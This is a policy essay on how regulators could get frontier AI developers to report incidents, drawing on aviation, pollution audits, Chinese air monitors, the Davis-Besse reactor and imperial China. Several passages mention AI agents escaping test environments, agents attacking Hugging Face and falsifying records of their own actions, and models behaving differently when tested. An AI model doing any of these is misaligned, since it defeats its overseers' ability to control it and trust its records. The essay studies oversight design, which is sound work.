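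In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew had to abandon a take-off at Schiphol, in the Netherlands, because another airliner was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Even so, reports from Dutch controllers fell by half, according to the journalist Moxon. Similarly, after Yang Guozhong investigated the governor who reported floods in 754, nobody dared to report a disaster.

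These before-and-after comparisons come from small countries, and other things may have changed at the same time. But they agree with the collapse of the FAA's early scheme and with a wider review by the safety researchers Dekker and Laursen, who find that reports increase greatly when systems become confidential and can stop altogether when reporters face exposure. In Denmark, publicity alone halved the number of reports. That supports California's decision to keep AI incident reports out of its public records, even though this makes them harder for outsiders to check.

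### Does immunity protect the negligent?

In 1979 Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, announced that he would abolish the waiver of penalties that came with filing a report, but keep the confidentiality. Eisenbraun records his evidence. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but immunity had blocked another 116. A report then protected everyone involved in an incident, not just the person who sent it, and the FAA had to drop its case even if the violation had happened in public view. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond also said that the FAA already knew about most of the problems the reports described.

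Kaplow and Shavell's theory partly supports Bond. They set the sanction for reporting at *p* × *s* because a lower one would weaken deterrence against harmful acts. A pilot who knows that filing a form will spare him any penalty has slightly less reason to be careful.

The pilots' groups and their allies in Congress replied that the damage was small. Congressman John Burton found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA about them within the 45 days allowed, and he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40%. Only about 3% of the reports concerned matters that the FAA might have punished. Pilots might still have withheld some of the other 97% if Bond had won, because a pilot often can't be sure whether he has broken a rule. Supporters added that none of the abuses had involved an accident, injury or death, but this point is weaker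 than it sounds because the programme had never covered accidents.

NASA wants pilots to fill out a report form whenever they are in doubt, and now gives the advice "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" in its newsletter.

Bond and his critics compromised later that year. Since then, immunity has covered only the person who reports, and only if he has a clean record and can prove he reported in time. The FAA still investigates and can record a violation, which makes the pilot ineligible for immunity next time. Eisenbraun worried that people with an earlier violation would stop reporting. Some may have, but overall the system has grown enormously. The compromise is good evidence that a regulator can deny protection to repeat offenders without losing most of its reports.

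### India, Korea and the missing half of the bargain

Few governments have applied these lessons to AI. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents, and 19 of these state no consequence for failing to report. Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own.

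India is the only one that deliberately left out penalties. Its national guidelines propose a database where people could report AI incidents without fear of punishment, and an advisory committee on AI in finance recommended "a tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. Under Korea's guidelines for the financial sector, a financial company should tell its supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has occurred or may occur. This covers near misses, and the company doesn't have to decide first whether the danger was serious enough to report.

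The European Code of Practice defines near misses, but a developer has to act on one only if it has reasonable grounds to think that the event seriously undermines its case for the model's safety. Schwab and colleagues borrow the term "detection asymmetry" for this situation, in which the developer both sees the problem and decides whether anyone else hears about it.

Korea's wording is better for a regulator that wants early warnings, but the guidelines are voluntary and set no penalty for silence. Unlike India's documents, they also don't promise leniency to a company that reports. A Korean bank that reported would be admitting a possible weakness to its supervisor. It may report anyway, because ignoring a supervisor's guidance is unwise, but the reporting condition gives it little encouragement.

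India's approach has a different gap, because it promises not to punish reports but does not punish silence either. Immunity is valuable to an American pilot because the FAA will punish him if it discovers a violation he did not report. Without that threat, immunity removes one reason to hide an incident but gives no reason to take the trouble to describe it. It is too early to know how well either country's approach works, since India has not yet built its database, and neither country's reporting rules apply to the companies that develop the models.

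None of the surveyed rules requires anyone to combine reports from different developers either. If two companies' models escaped their test environments through the same flaw, each regulator might have one report and not know that it was part of a pattern. The airline whose plane narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 was in much the same position.

### A bargain for frontier developers

Aviation's terms for immunity would need changes before they suited an AI company. A pilot is usually aboard the aircraft he endangers, so he has a strong reason to be careful even if nobody will punish him. A developer's executives are in much less danger from their own models than the public is, so immunity would probably weaken their caution more than a pilot's. NASA can also keep a pilot anonymous among thousands, but removing the company's name from a report about a frontier model would rarely conceal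 which of about five laboratories had sent it. If each loss of control counted as a violation, the requirement of a clean record for five years would exclude a developer such as OpenAI, which has had 80 or more.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest a more flexible arrangement than complete immunity, in which the reward for confessing is largest when the authority is unlikely to find out by itself and small when it already has most of the evidence. The FAA roughly follows this principle by excluding accidents. Accidents leave wreckage and witnesses, so investigators don't need the pilot to tell them that one has happened.

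An AI regulator could promise not to revoke a licence over an internal near miss that the developer reported within a few days. It could offer a smaller concession for an incident that harmed people outside the company, since the regulator would probably have learned of that anyway. A developer that concealed either would risk its licence. In the earlier example, the promise would cut the chance that reporting a near miss ends the licence from 5% to zero, so even a 1% chance of discovery would make reporting the better choice for the developer.

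The objection about negligence has more force here than it had in aviation. If a developer reported the same kind of escape every month and never repaired the cause, a promise to protect it indefinitely would be absurd. The regulator could limit the promise to inadvertent incidents and require the developer to fix the fault by a set date. The developer could then lose its licence for failing to make the repair, but not for reporting the fault. Developers would still have some reason to hide faults they could not fix, and those may be the most dangerous ones.

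A regulator that made this promise would also have to stop treating the number of reports as a measure of safety. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports it receives. ACSF (2026) says that its reports are good at showing where risk is concentrated but can't yet show how much it has changed. A regulator could use reports like these to decide which test environment to inspect first, but it would need evidence that did not depend on a developer's willingness to report when deciding whether that developer should keep its licence.

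## Evidence that the licensee does not control

A developer that could lose its licence for hiding an incident has reason to report it if the regulator is likely enough to find out anyway. The Qing emperors tried to improve their chances of finding out with secret memorials and separate reports on rain and grain prices, but in Gansu the officials who ran the fraud also supplied most of the figures. Modern regulators have used auditors, automatic instruments and on-site inspectors, and each of these has sometimes failed too.

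### Auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories likely to pollute heavily. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, although a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false readings.

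*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audit results unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement on the 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the factories, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The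 remaining factories kept hiring their own auditors.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. These auditors had reported 7% of the factories over the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had reported 73% of factories just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, where the colleges found 19%. China's provinces had reported accidental deaths in a similar pattern, but in Gujarat the second set of measurements showed that the auditors were inventing figures. Some of the invented figures made clean factories look dirtier than they were, presumably because writing down a figure just under the limit cost less than measuring.

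Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old arrangement falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new arrangement reduced these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more honestly when someone other than the factory assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from better auditors.

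Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that accurate reports changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases when a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in over 70% when a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

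The experiment tested the whole package together, so we can't tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The trial lasted only two years, and given longer, factories might have found ways to influence the colleges as well. Around three in ten factories submitted no audit in a given year. Some were exempt or had closed, but under the old arrangement the dirtiest factories seem to have been especially likely to send nothing. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per factory.

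### China's air monitors

Until about 2013, local environmental bureaus in China measured air pollution and sent the figures to the central government, which did not validate them. Local officials' promotion depended partly on meeting the government's targets, and they could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a system that sends readings to the capital in real time and raises an alert when readings from neighbouring stations are inconsistent.

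*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings from just before and just after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the change. The stations still used the same PM10 equipment, and satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air itself had not become dirtier. The earlier reports had left out roughly a third of the pollution.

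In 33 of the 74 cities with separate estimates, the rise was too large to put down to chance. Poorer cities and more polluted ones had hidden more. The government expected the new system to cost over two billion yuan, mostly for equipment to measure other pollutants.

Real-time reporting prevents officials from editing air-quality readings, but they can still interfere with what the monitors measure. Some have sprayed water around monitoring stations. A city could also clean the air near its monitors and neglect other districts.

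Another weakness is that the people who run the instruments can be influenced. From 2016 the environment ministry hired six companies to operate the stations and paid all their costs, much as the Gujarat researchers had paid the auditors. A city could not withhold the fee from a company whose readings it disliked, but it could offer the company other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that the chance of a city giving a contract to the company that monitored it rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such a contract, reported levels of PM2.5, the finer particles, fell by about 6%, while satellite estimates did not change. Local authorities also became less likely to penalise polluters near the stations.

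The readings were still much better than those local bureaus had edited by hand. But the result shows that central payment is not enough if the monitored party can reward the monitor in other ways. An AI developer could offer its auditor consulting work, research grants, early access to models or a well-paid job, so a regulator would have to restrict these as well.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

Inspectors who work on site every day should be harder to deceive than an auditor who visits three times a year, but they can still miss serious damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had two resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio where workers found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel in March 2002.

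GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, reports that cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and, over several years, eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, kept the water in. If the lining had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

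The inspectors had known about many of the signs. Acid deposits had clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and between late 1998 and May 2001 staff had to clean the building's air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before, 28 times. A company official said he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid in 2000. Nobody had taught the inspector what such deposits might mean. He did not remember the photographs, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant.

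The official measures did not reveal the damage either. The NRC allowed up to one gallon of unexplained leakage a minute. Davis-Besse's rate rose to as much as 0.8 gallons in 1998, mostly because of a faulty valve. After a repair in 1999, it stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons, well within the limit but more than double the old rate. The leak that made the hole was probably about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. The NRC also gave plants colour-coded ratings based on inspections and on figures that the operators supplied. Davis-Besse received only green, the best rating, until workers found the hole.

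These good ratings made the corrosion harder to find, because the NRC sent fewer inspectors to plants it considered good performers. From 2000 it also told inspectors to leave minor matters out of their reports. The leaks counted as minor, so inspectors stopped including them, and specialists who might have recognised the danger never heard about them.

The operator, FirstEnergy, also misled the NRC. In August 2001, after inspectors found serious cracks at a similar plant in South Carolina, the NRC asked operators to check their reactors by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy sent five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough. *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (Department of Justice, 2006) records the company's admission that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. Prosecutors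 alleged that the letters described inspections of parts of the lid that nobody could have inspected. A jury later convicted two of the three people charged.

The NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant down, but it believed it needed direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the plant down and looking. It settled for a shutdown in February 2002, and later estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to thirteen months.

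Workers found the hole during an inspection the NRC had demanded because of cracks at another company's plant. The NRC learned more from comparing similar reactors than from its people at Davis-Besse. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) concludes that the damage was preventable and that the agency had failed to combine information it already had. The digest also describes another compulsory inspection at Davis-Besse, in 2010, that found new cracks before they could cause similar damage.

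### Who would see an escape inside a laboratory

Suppose an AI agent gets out of its test environment on a developer's own servers, engineers shut it down within an hour, and nobody outside the company is affected. Of the six kinds of evidence that might reveal such incidents to a regulator, two almost certainly would not reveal this one.

| Source | Who would pay | Would it reveal the escape? |
|---|---|---|
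| Government evaluators inside the company | The government, perhaps through a levy on developers | Yes, if they have access to the right systems |
| Outside auditors | The developer, unless the law changes this | Perhaps, months later, if the records survive |
| Logs of internal use | The developer | Yes, if the logs are complete and someone examines them |
| Whistleblowers | Nobody, but the employee risks a career | Yes, if someone who knows decides to speak |
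| Watchdog groups | The groups and their supporters | No, unless someone leaks it to them |
| Victims | The victims | No, because there are none |

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Like the inspectors at Davis-Besse, they would be on site but could still miss the significance of what they saw. OpenAI's own staff let the hacking test continue after the alert in June 2026, and a government evaluator working beside them might have done the same. Evaluators would need regular briefings on what had gone wrong at other laboratories, and a way to report small oddities without first showing that they were important.

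They would also need access. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, observes that outside testers, including government institutes, often see less of a model than the company's own testers do. Mehta proposes counting hours of testing in a way that allows for this:

weighted hours = hours × independence × access

The independence and access weights both run up to 1. Full access to a model's internals counts as 1, and access only to its answers as 0.2. Wholly independent testers who saw only the model's answers would therefore contribute 200 weighted hours in 1,000 hours of testing. The company's own staff, with full access and an independence weight of 0.3, would contribute 300 in the same time. Mehta's access weights are only placeholders, and hours measure the testers' effort rather than what they found. But the calculation shows why a developer's claim that outsiders tested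 a model for 1,000 hours may mean very little.

Unlike a chimney or a reactor lid, a model may also distort the results of a test by behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Auditing the auditors

Under the federal accord of September 2026, AI companies choose their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would at least require verifiers to have a federal licence, but Gujarat's audit firms also needed certification from the state, and that did not keep them honest.

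A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that every developer paid into. It could not copy the experiment exactly, because auditors need months to understand how a frontier laboratory works, and reassigning them at random every year would waste much of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated businesses. With only about five laboratories, there might also be few qualified auditors who had never worked for any of them.

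An auditor's work is also harder to repeat for AI than for factory pollution. A factory's chimney is usually still smoking two weeks later, so a second team can measure it again, but an escaped AI agent may be gone within the hour. A second team could rerun a test or reread the logs, but it could not observe the original event.

Planting harmless incidents might work better. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the authority secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could similarly arrange for a few agents to "escape" into a sealed part of a developer's network and see whether the escapes are reported.

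If the regulator planted 20 escapes in a year and the developer reported 12 of them, the developer would seem to notice and report about 60% of escapes. If it also reported 30 real ones, the true number would probably be around 50. The regulator could not get this estimate from the developer's reports alone. The estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted escapes, the share reported could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real escapes between about 37 and 83.

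The method would not show whether the developer had missed the other escapes or withheld them. It would also fail if staff learned to recognise the planted escapes, since they could report all of those and hide the real ones. At least one person at the company would probably have to know about each exercise to make sure it was safe.

### Logs that the developer cannot rewrite

Automatic logs are the closest equivalent to China's air monitors. They could cover every internal use of a model, including on projects that evaluators don't know about. Mehta argues that internal use is among the least governed parts of AI, because most rules apply when a company releases a product. After an incident at one company, investigators could also search another company's older logs for similar events that nobody understood at the time.

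The developer may not want to send the regulator a full log of what its researchers do, and it wouldn't have to. Each hour it could send a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from the log. If anyone later changed even one entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprint. After an incident, the regulator could demand the full log and check it against the fingerprints to make sure nobody had rewritten it.

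A matching fingerprint would prove only that the log had not changed since the developer sent it. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents falsified records of their own actions, and a fingerprint taken afterwards would have preserved the false entries. A developer could also run a model on machines that kept no log. The regulator would therefore need evidence that the developer does not control, such as a data centre's own records of computing time and electricity. If the data centre had recorded a million hours of chip use and the logs accounted for only 800,000, the regulator would have good reason to visit.

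Someone also has to read the logs. OpenAI's new monitoring already uses a lot of computing power, and a government office could hardly repeat all of it. The office could check a random sample, as the engineering colleges did, and look closely at any period when the company's own monitor raised an alarm.

### Employees, watchdogs and victims

An employee can tell a regulator things that are not in any log, such as that an executive asked the team not to write anything down. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group who qualify and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The law's main protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovered that a model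 had escaped while fixing a server might not qualify.

The difference could be large. In the earlier example, an incident that a hundred employees knew about had a 63% chance of leaking. If only ten have legal protection, and fear cuts each unprotected employee's chance of speaking from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of a leak falls to about 17%. Wider protection would bring more mistaken and malicious complaints, but a regulator can investigate those, which it can't do for an incident it never hears about.

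Outside groups can check whether companies keep their published promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, its first model to get that rating. The Midas Project said that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

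OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work alone for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on indirect tests of this ability because it had no definitive one. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

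The complaint was useful because it exposed an unclear promise within days of the release. But the Midas Project could compare only what OpenAI had published, and could not inspect the safeguards themselves. This kind of checking also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer with a vague framework is harder to accuse than one that has made specific commitments.

Victims can report an attack without access to the company, and they have good reason to. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did. But a regulator that relied on victims' reports would learn about escapes only after they had hurt someone, and would miss earlier, harmless ones that might have served as warnings.

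A regulator can combine several sources, provided that they fail for different reasons. If an evaluator, an auditor and a whistleblower each had an independent 20% chance of revealing a hidden incident, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of them would reveal it. That is nearly enough to make reporting worthwhile for a developer that expects a 50% chance of losing its licence if it reports the incident. But if the evaluator and the auditor both relied on the same log, and the whistleblower knew only what was in it, one false entry could mislead all three.

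## What it takes to withdraw permission

A regulator with several good sources of evidence still has to act on what it learns. Officials in imperial China could blame the emperor for a flood, and he could blame himself, but no minister, priest or court had the authority to announce that Heaven had withdrawn the mandate from his dynasty. Powerful ministers occasionally deposed an emperor. In 74 BCE Huo Guang removed one after 27 days, but he replaced him with another member of the imperial family, and the Han dynasty continued. A dynasty lost the mandate only when someone from another family took the throne and kept it.

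### How a dynasty fell

The historian Sima Qian describes how the first great rebellion against an imperial dynasty began, under the Qin in 209 BCE. Heavy rain held up 900 conscripts on their way to a frontier post. By his account, the penalty was death for both arriving late and rebelling, so two of their leaders, Chen Sheng and Wu Guang, decided they had nothing to lose. To persuade the others, they wrote "Chen Sheng will be king" on a strip of silk and hid it in the belly of a fish, which the men bought for dinner. The revolt spread quickly. Chen Sheng was dead within months, but the Qin fell about three years after the revolt began, and another rebel founded the Han.

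Sima Qian served the Han dynasty, which had reason to make Qin law look savage. Qin legal texts that archaeologists found in 1975 prescribe only a fine for labourers who arrived late, and excuse them if it rained. Soldiers may have faced harsher rules, though.

The Ming dynasty fell in a similar way. After years of drought in the north, the rebel Li Zicheng took Beijing in April 1644, and the last emperor, who had issued several self-blame edicts, hanged himself. Manchu armies drove Li out about six weeks later and established Qing rule there. Qing scholars wrote the official history of the Ming, including a long treatise on its omens, a task that would have fallen to Li's scholars if he had held the city.

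Such lists can't show that disasters brought dynasties down, because their compilers started with a dynasty that had fallen and looked back for warnings. A fair test also has to include disasters that dynasties survived.

### Drought and sweet potatoes

In *Weather Shocks, Sweet Potatoes and Peasant Revolts in Historical China*, the economist Ruixue Jia (2014) compared weather and revolts in 267 prefectures, the districts below a province, over four centuries. An exceptional drought raised the chance of a peasant revolt in a prefecture that year by about 0.7 percentage points, to more than twice the average.

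The effect is large, but revolts were rare. Jia's figures imply that a prefecture in exceptional drought still had less than a 1.5% chance of a revolt that year, so anyone who took drought as a sign of imminent local revolt would nearly always have been wrong.

Jia also examined the effect of the sweet potato, which survives drought much better than rice or wheat. It reached different provinces at different times between the 1570s and the 1760s, so Jia could compare how strongly drought affected revolts before and after each province adopted it. Once a province had sweet potatoes, an exceptional drought added only about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a revolt.

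In a working paper with the same title, Jia (2011) examined whether provinces that adopted the crop early were already calmer or better governed. They had not had noticeably fewer revolts before adopting it, and maize, another new crop that spread in the same period, did not weaken the link between drought and revolt. The maize estimates are imprecise, however, which weakens this check. The weather data also come partly from local histories, whose compilers may have been more likely to record a drought if a revolt followed.

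In the working paper, floods had no significant effect on revolts, although officials read them as omens as readily as droughts. Jia suggests this is because floods were shorter, covered less ground and made it harder to assemble a rebellion. On this evidence, people rebelled mainly because they were hungry. Droughts were equally visible to peasants with and without sweet potatoes, but those who had something to eat mostly did not rebel.

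### Eclipses and harmless earthquakes

Disasters may also have led to revolts because they were signs that everyone could see. A peasant who hates the government may still be afraid to rebel alone. If everyone in the district sees the same sign and knows what it is supposed to mean, each person has some reason to think the others may rise too. Chen Sheng's fish gave 900 men this kind of shared sign.

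Researchers can't use drought to separate the two explanations well, because it causes hunger and was also read as a sign of misrule. Disease poses the same problem. Su, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Epidemics, Civil Societies, and Conflicts in Imperial China*, attribute the conflicts that followed epidemics both to scarcity and to the damage epidemics did to the ruler's legitimacy. To isolate the effect of a sign, researchers need one that harms nobody.

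A total solar eclipse is close to an ideal test, because the orbits of the earth and moon alone determine which long, narrow strip of land it darkens. Miao, Ponticelli and Shao (2021), in *Eclipses and the Memory of Revolutions*, matched the paths of eclipses to 1,806 rebellions that local chronicles recorded under the Qing dynasty. A county that experienced a total eclipse was about 17.5% more likely to have a rebellion that year. If its usual chance was 1 in 100, an eclipse would have raised it to a little under 1.2 in 100.

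Earthquakes provide a second test. In *Shaking Legitimacy*, Bai (2023) found that conflict also rose where people could feel a tremor too weak to damage anything. An earlier abstract, *Shaking Legitimacy* (2021), reports that the effect was much larger in regions divided by ethnicity and language, where people would normally have found it hardest to organise. That is what one would expect if the tremor helped them to coordinate.

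So signs had some effect of their own, but hunger seems to have mattered far more. An exceptional drought more than doubled the chance of a revolt, while an eclipse raised it by less than a fifth. The comparison is rough, because Jia counted only 227 revolts between 1470 and 1900, while Miao and colleagues used local records that include many smaller ones. Some of the eclipse effect could also come from chroniclers who thought a rebellion more worth recording in a year with an eclipse.

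Confucian teaching seems to have both strengthened and weakened rulers. Kung and Ma (2014), in *Can cultural norms reduce conflicts?*, studied Qing counties between about 1651 and 1910, and measured the strength of Confucian norms by the number of Confucian temples and of women honoured for chastity. Crop failure led to rebellion everywhere, but significantly less in the more Confucian counties. This may be because the doctrine told people to obey, although temples may also have been more common where the state was stronger. Miao and colleagues, however, found that eclipses had more effect where Confucianism was more widespread. The Confucian classics, which every examination candidate memorised, taught that an eclipse was a judgement on the ruler.

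These studies explain local revolts rather than the loss of the mandate itself. Too few dynasties have fallen for anyone to do the same calculation for the fall of a dynasty.

AI incidents can also serve as public signs. Members of Congress introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Each of them could see that colleagues, voters and journalists had read the same news. An equally serious incident reported confidentially to a California office would not have created that shared knowledge. Confidentiality encourages developers to report incidents, but it also deprives a developer's opponents of a public event to organise around.

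### A penalty too large to use

The Qing dynasty faced nearly seven recorded rebellions a year but lost the throne only once in 268 years, to the revolution that began in 1911, so its risk of losing the mandate averaged about 0.4% a year. An emperor who halved that risk by repairing dykes and dismissing corrupt governors would have lowered it by about 0.2 percentage points, a change he could never have observed. Terrible as the threat was, it therefore gave him hardly any guidance about whether to repair a particular dyke.

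Applying the penalty was also ruinous for everyone else, because replacing a dynasty meant fighting a civil war. Most people who wanted a new dynasty would therefore put up with a great deal of bad government before they rebelled.

Short of losing the Mandate, emperors mostly faced lesser penalties. Emperors issued self-blame edicts, dismissed ministers and eased burdens on the people, and Miao and colleagues note that after an eclipse they might also let more candidates pass the examinations. The emperor chose these measures himself, and they were often inadequate, but they were mild enough to use after an ordinary bad year.

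Chen Sheng's story shows the danger of punishing a small offence as severely as a large one. If a developer expects to lose its licence over one escaped agent, it has no further reason not to conceal the next ten.

### Five columns for a nuclear reactor

The NRC, which regulates American reactors, can order a reactor to shut down, but it has a series of milder responses to try first. It rates problems by their safety significance as Green (very low), White (low to moderate), Yellow (substantial) or Red (high). These ratings place each reactor in one of five columns of the NRC's "action matrix". The agency's staff manual, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, sets out how the NRC responds in each column.

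| Column | What puts a reactor there | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Every rating is Green | Normal inspections; the operator fixes minor problems itself |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or two Whites in one broad area of performance | The operator analyses the cause, and inspectors review its analysis |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow or, until 2026, three Whites in the same area | A deeper inspection, in which the NRC checks for itself how far the problem extends, and normally a public meeting |
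| 4. Multiple or repetitive problems | One Red, several Yellows, or serious weaknesses that persist or spread | A broad inspection, an outside review of safety culture, a meeting with the NRC's commissioners and a written list of commitments; the NRC considers further orders, including shutdown |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | An order to shut down |

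An operator can't leave a column just by waiting for its figures to improve. If an indicator turns White and then returns to Green, the White rating still counts until inspectors are satisfied that the operator has dealt with the cause. A reactor in Column 4 must also meet its written commitments before it can move. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer under scrutiny after a bad quarter, even if the next one was quiet.

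Most reactors stay in or near Column 1, the mildest. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), a table from an anti-nuclear group, gives the average column for each of 106 reactors from late 2000 to the end of 2023. The overall average was 1.22. One reactor at LaSalle in Illinois was in Column 1 throughout, while the worst, Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, averaged 2.28. Reactors have hardly ever been placed in the last column. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Safety Imperfection* counts two there, but both were under a separate process for plants that had already shut down.

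The middle columns seem to have changed how some operators behaved. Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) describes how Arizona Public Service, which runs the Palo Verde plant, at first blamed its falling ratings on isolated events and statistical flukes, which sometimes do explain a few bad results. But the ratings brought extra inspectors, who found more such events. As the reactors slid into Columns 3 and 4, the company replaced the plant's senior managers, without the NRC having to close a reactor.

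Publicity is part of the penalty. Before 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept a public Watch List of poorly performing plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the list named 14 of roughly 110 reactors in January 1997 and that owners hated being on it. In Denmark, publicity halved the number of aviation reports, but those reports came from people who could choose not to file them. Publishing an inspector's finding does less damage because the operator could not have withheld it, although it may still tempt the operator to make the figures it supplies itself look better.

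A graded system depends on accurate ratings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* points out that the Davis-Besse nuclear plant's ratings made it look like the best performer in the Midwest in the quarter when workers found a hole in its reactor vessel head.

### Three White findings

In January 2026 the NRC's commissioners loosened the system in two ways (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). A White finding no longer counts towards a reactor's column if the operator discovered the problem itself, though inspectors still check the repair. And several White findings together no longer put a reactor in Column 3.

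The first change resembles aviation's bargain with pilots, because operators are no longer penalised for looking for problems and finding them. The staff paper behind the decision, *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025), estimates that operators had identified about 20% of White findings themselves over the previous decade. Commissioner Crowell supported this change, although he opposed the other one.

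On accumulation, the staff argued that little would be lost, because no reactor had reached Column 3 by collecting White findings since 2015. Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, added that the system was never designed to predict trouble, and expressed trust in resident inspectors to notice a decline. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, replied that three White findings in one area suggest declining performance, and that a rule that no reactor has triggered may be working as intended.

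A rough calculation supports Crowell. Gavrilas counts 84 findings above Green between 2015 and 2024. If they had been spread at random over about 95 reactors, each reactor would have had about 0.09 a year, and its chance of three or more in one year would have been about 1 in 9,000. Across the whole country, that would happen about once a century. A reactor with three such findings in a year is therefore very unlikely to be an average reactor with bad luck, even if no single finding is alarming. An AI regulator should want a rule for adding up moderate failures, since OpenAI had several before July.

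Good years also weaken the system by encouraging cuts to inspection. In March 2026 the NRC voted for a leaner programme, and NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total reduction in baseline inspection hours at 38%, citing the industry's improved performance. The improvement may well be real, but after the cuts a fall in findings will be harder to interpret, because inspectors will have spent less time looking.

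### Could anyone suspend a frontier developer?

A frontier AI developer could reasonably doubt that a regulator would ever revoke its licence. One American reactor supplies roughly 0.2% of the country's electricity, and the grid can usually replace it, yet the NRC let Davis-Besse run for months after drafting an order to close it. The NRC later had to explain to the public why it had not shut Pilgrim, a Massachusetts plant that had fallen to Column 4. Revoking a frontier developer's licence could be harder, because there are only about five such developers. Hospitals, banks and government agencies may have built the developer's models into their work, its investors may have spent tens of billions of dollars, and officials may fear helping a foreign rival.

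A smaller penalty can deter a developer more than a larger one if the developer thinks the regulator is more likely to impose it. Suppose the licence is worth $100 billion, as in the earlier example, but the developer thinks there is only a 1% chance that the regulator would dare to revoke it after a serious failure. The expected cost of revocation is then $1 billion. If a month's ban on new training runs would cost the developer $2 billion, and it thinks there is an 80% chance that the regulator would impose one, the expected cost of the ban is $1.6 billion.

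How hard it is to suspend a licence depends largely on what the suspension would stop. A ban on new training runs is the easiest to impose because it takes nothing away from existing customers. OpenAI's own pauses after the July attack apparently did the company no lasting damage. But a ban on training doesn't affect models that already exist.

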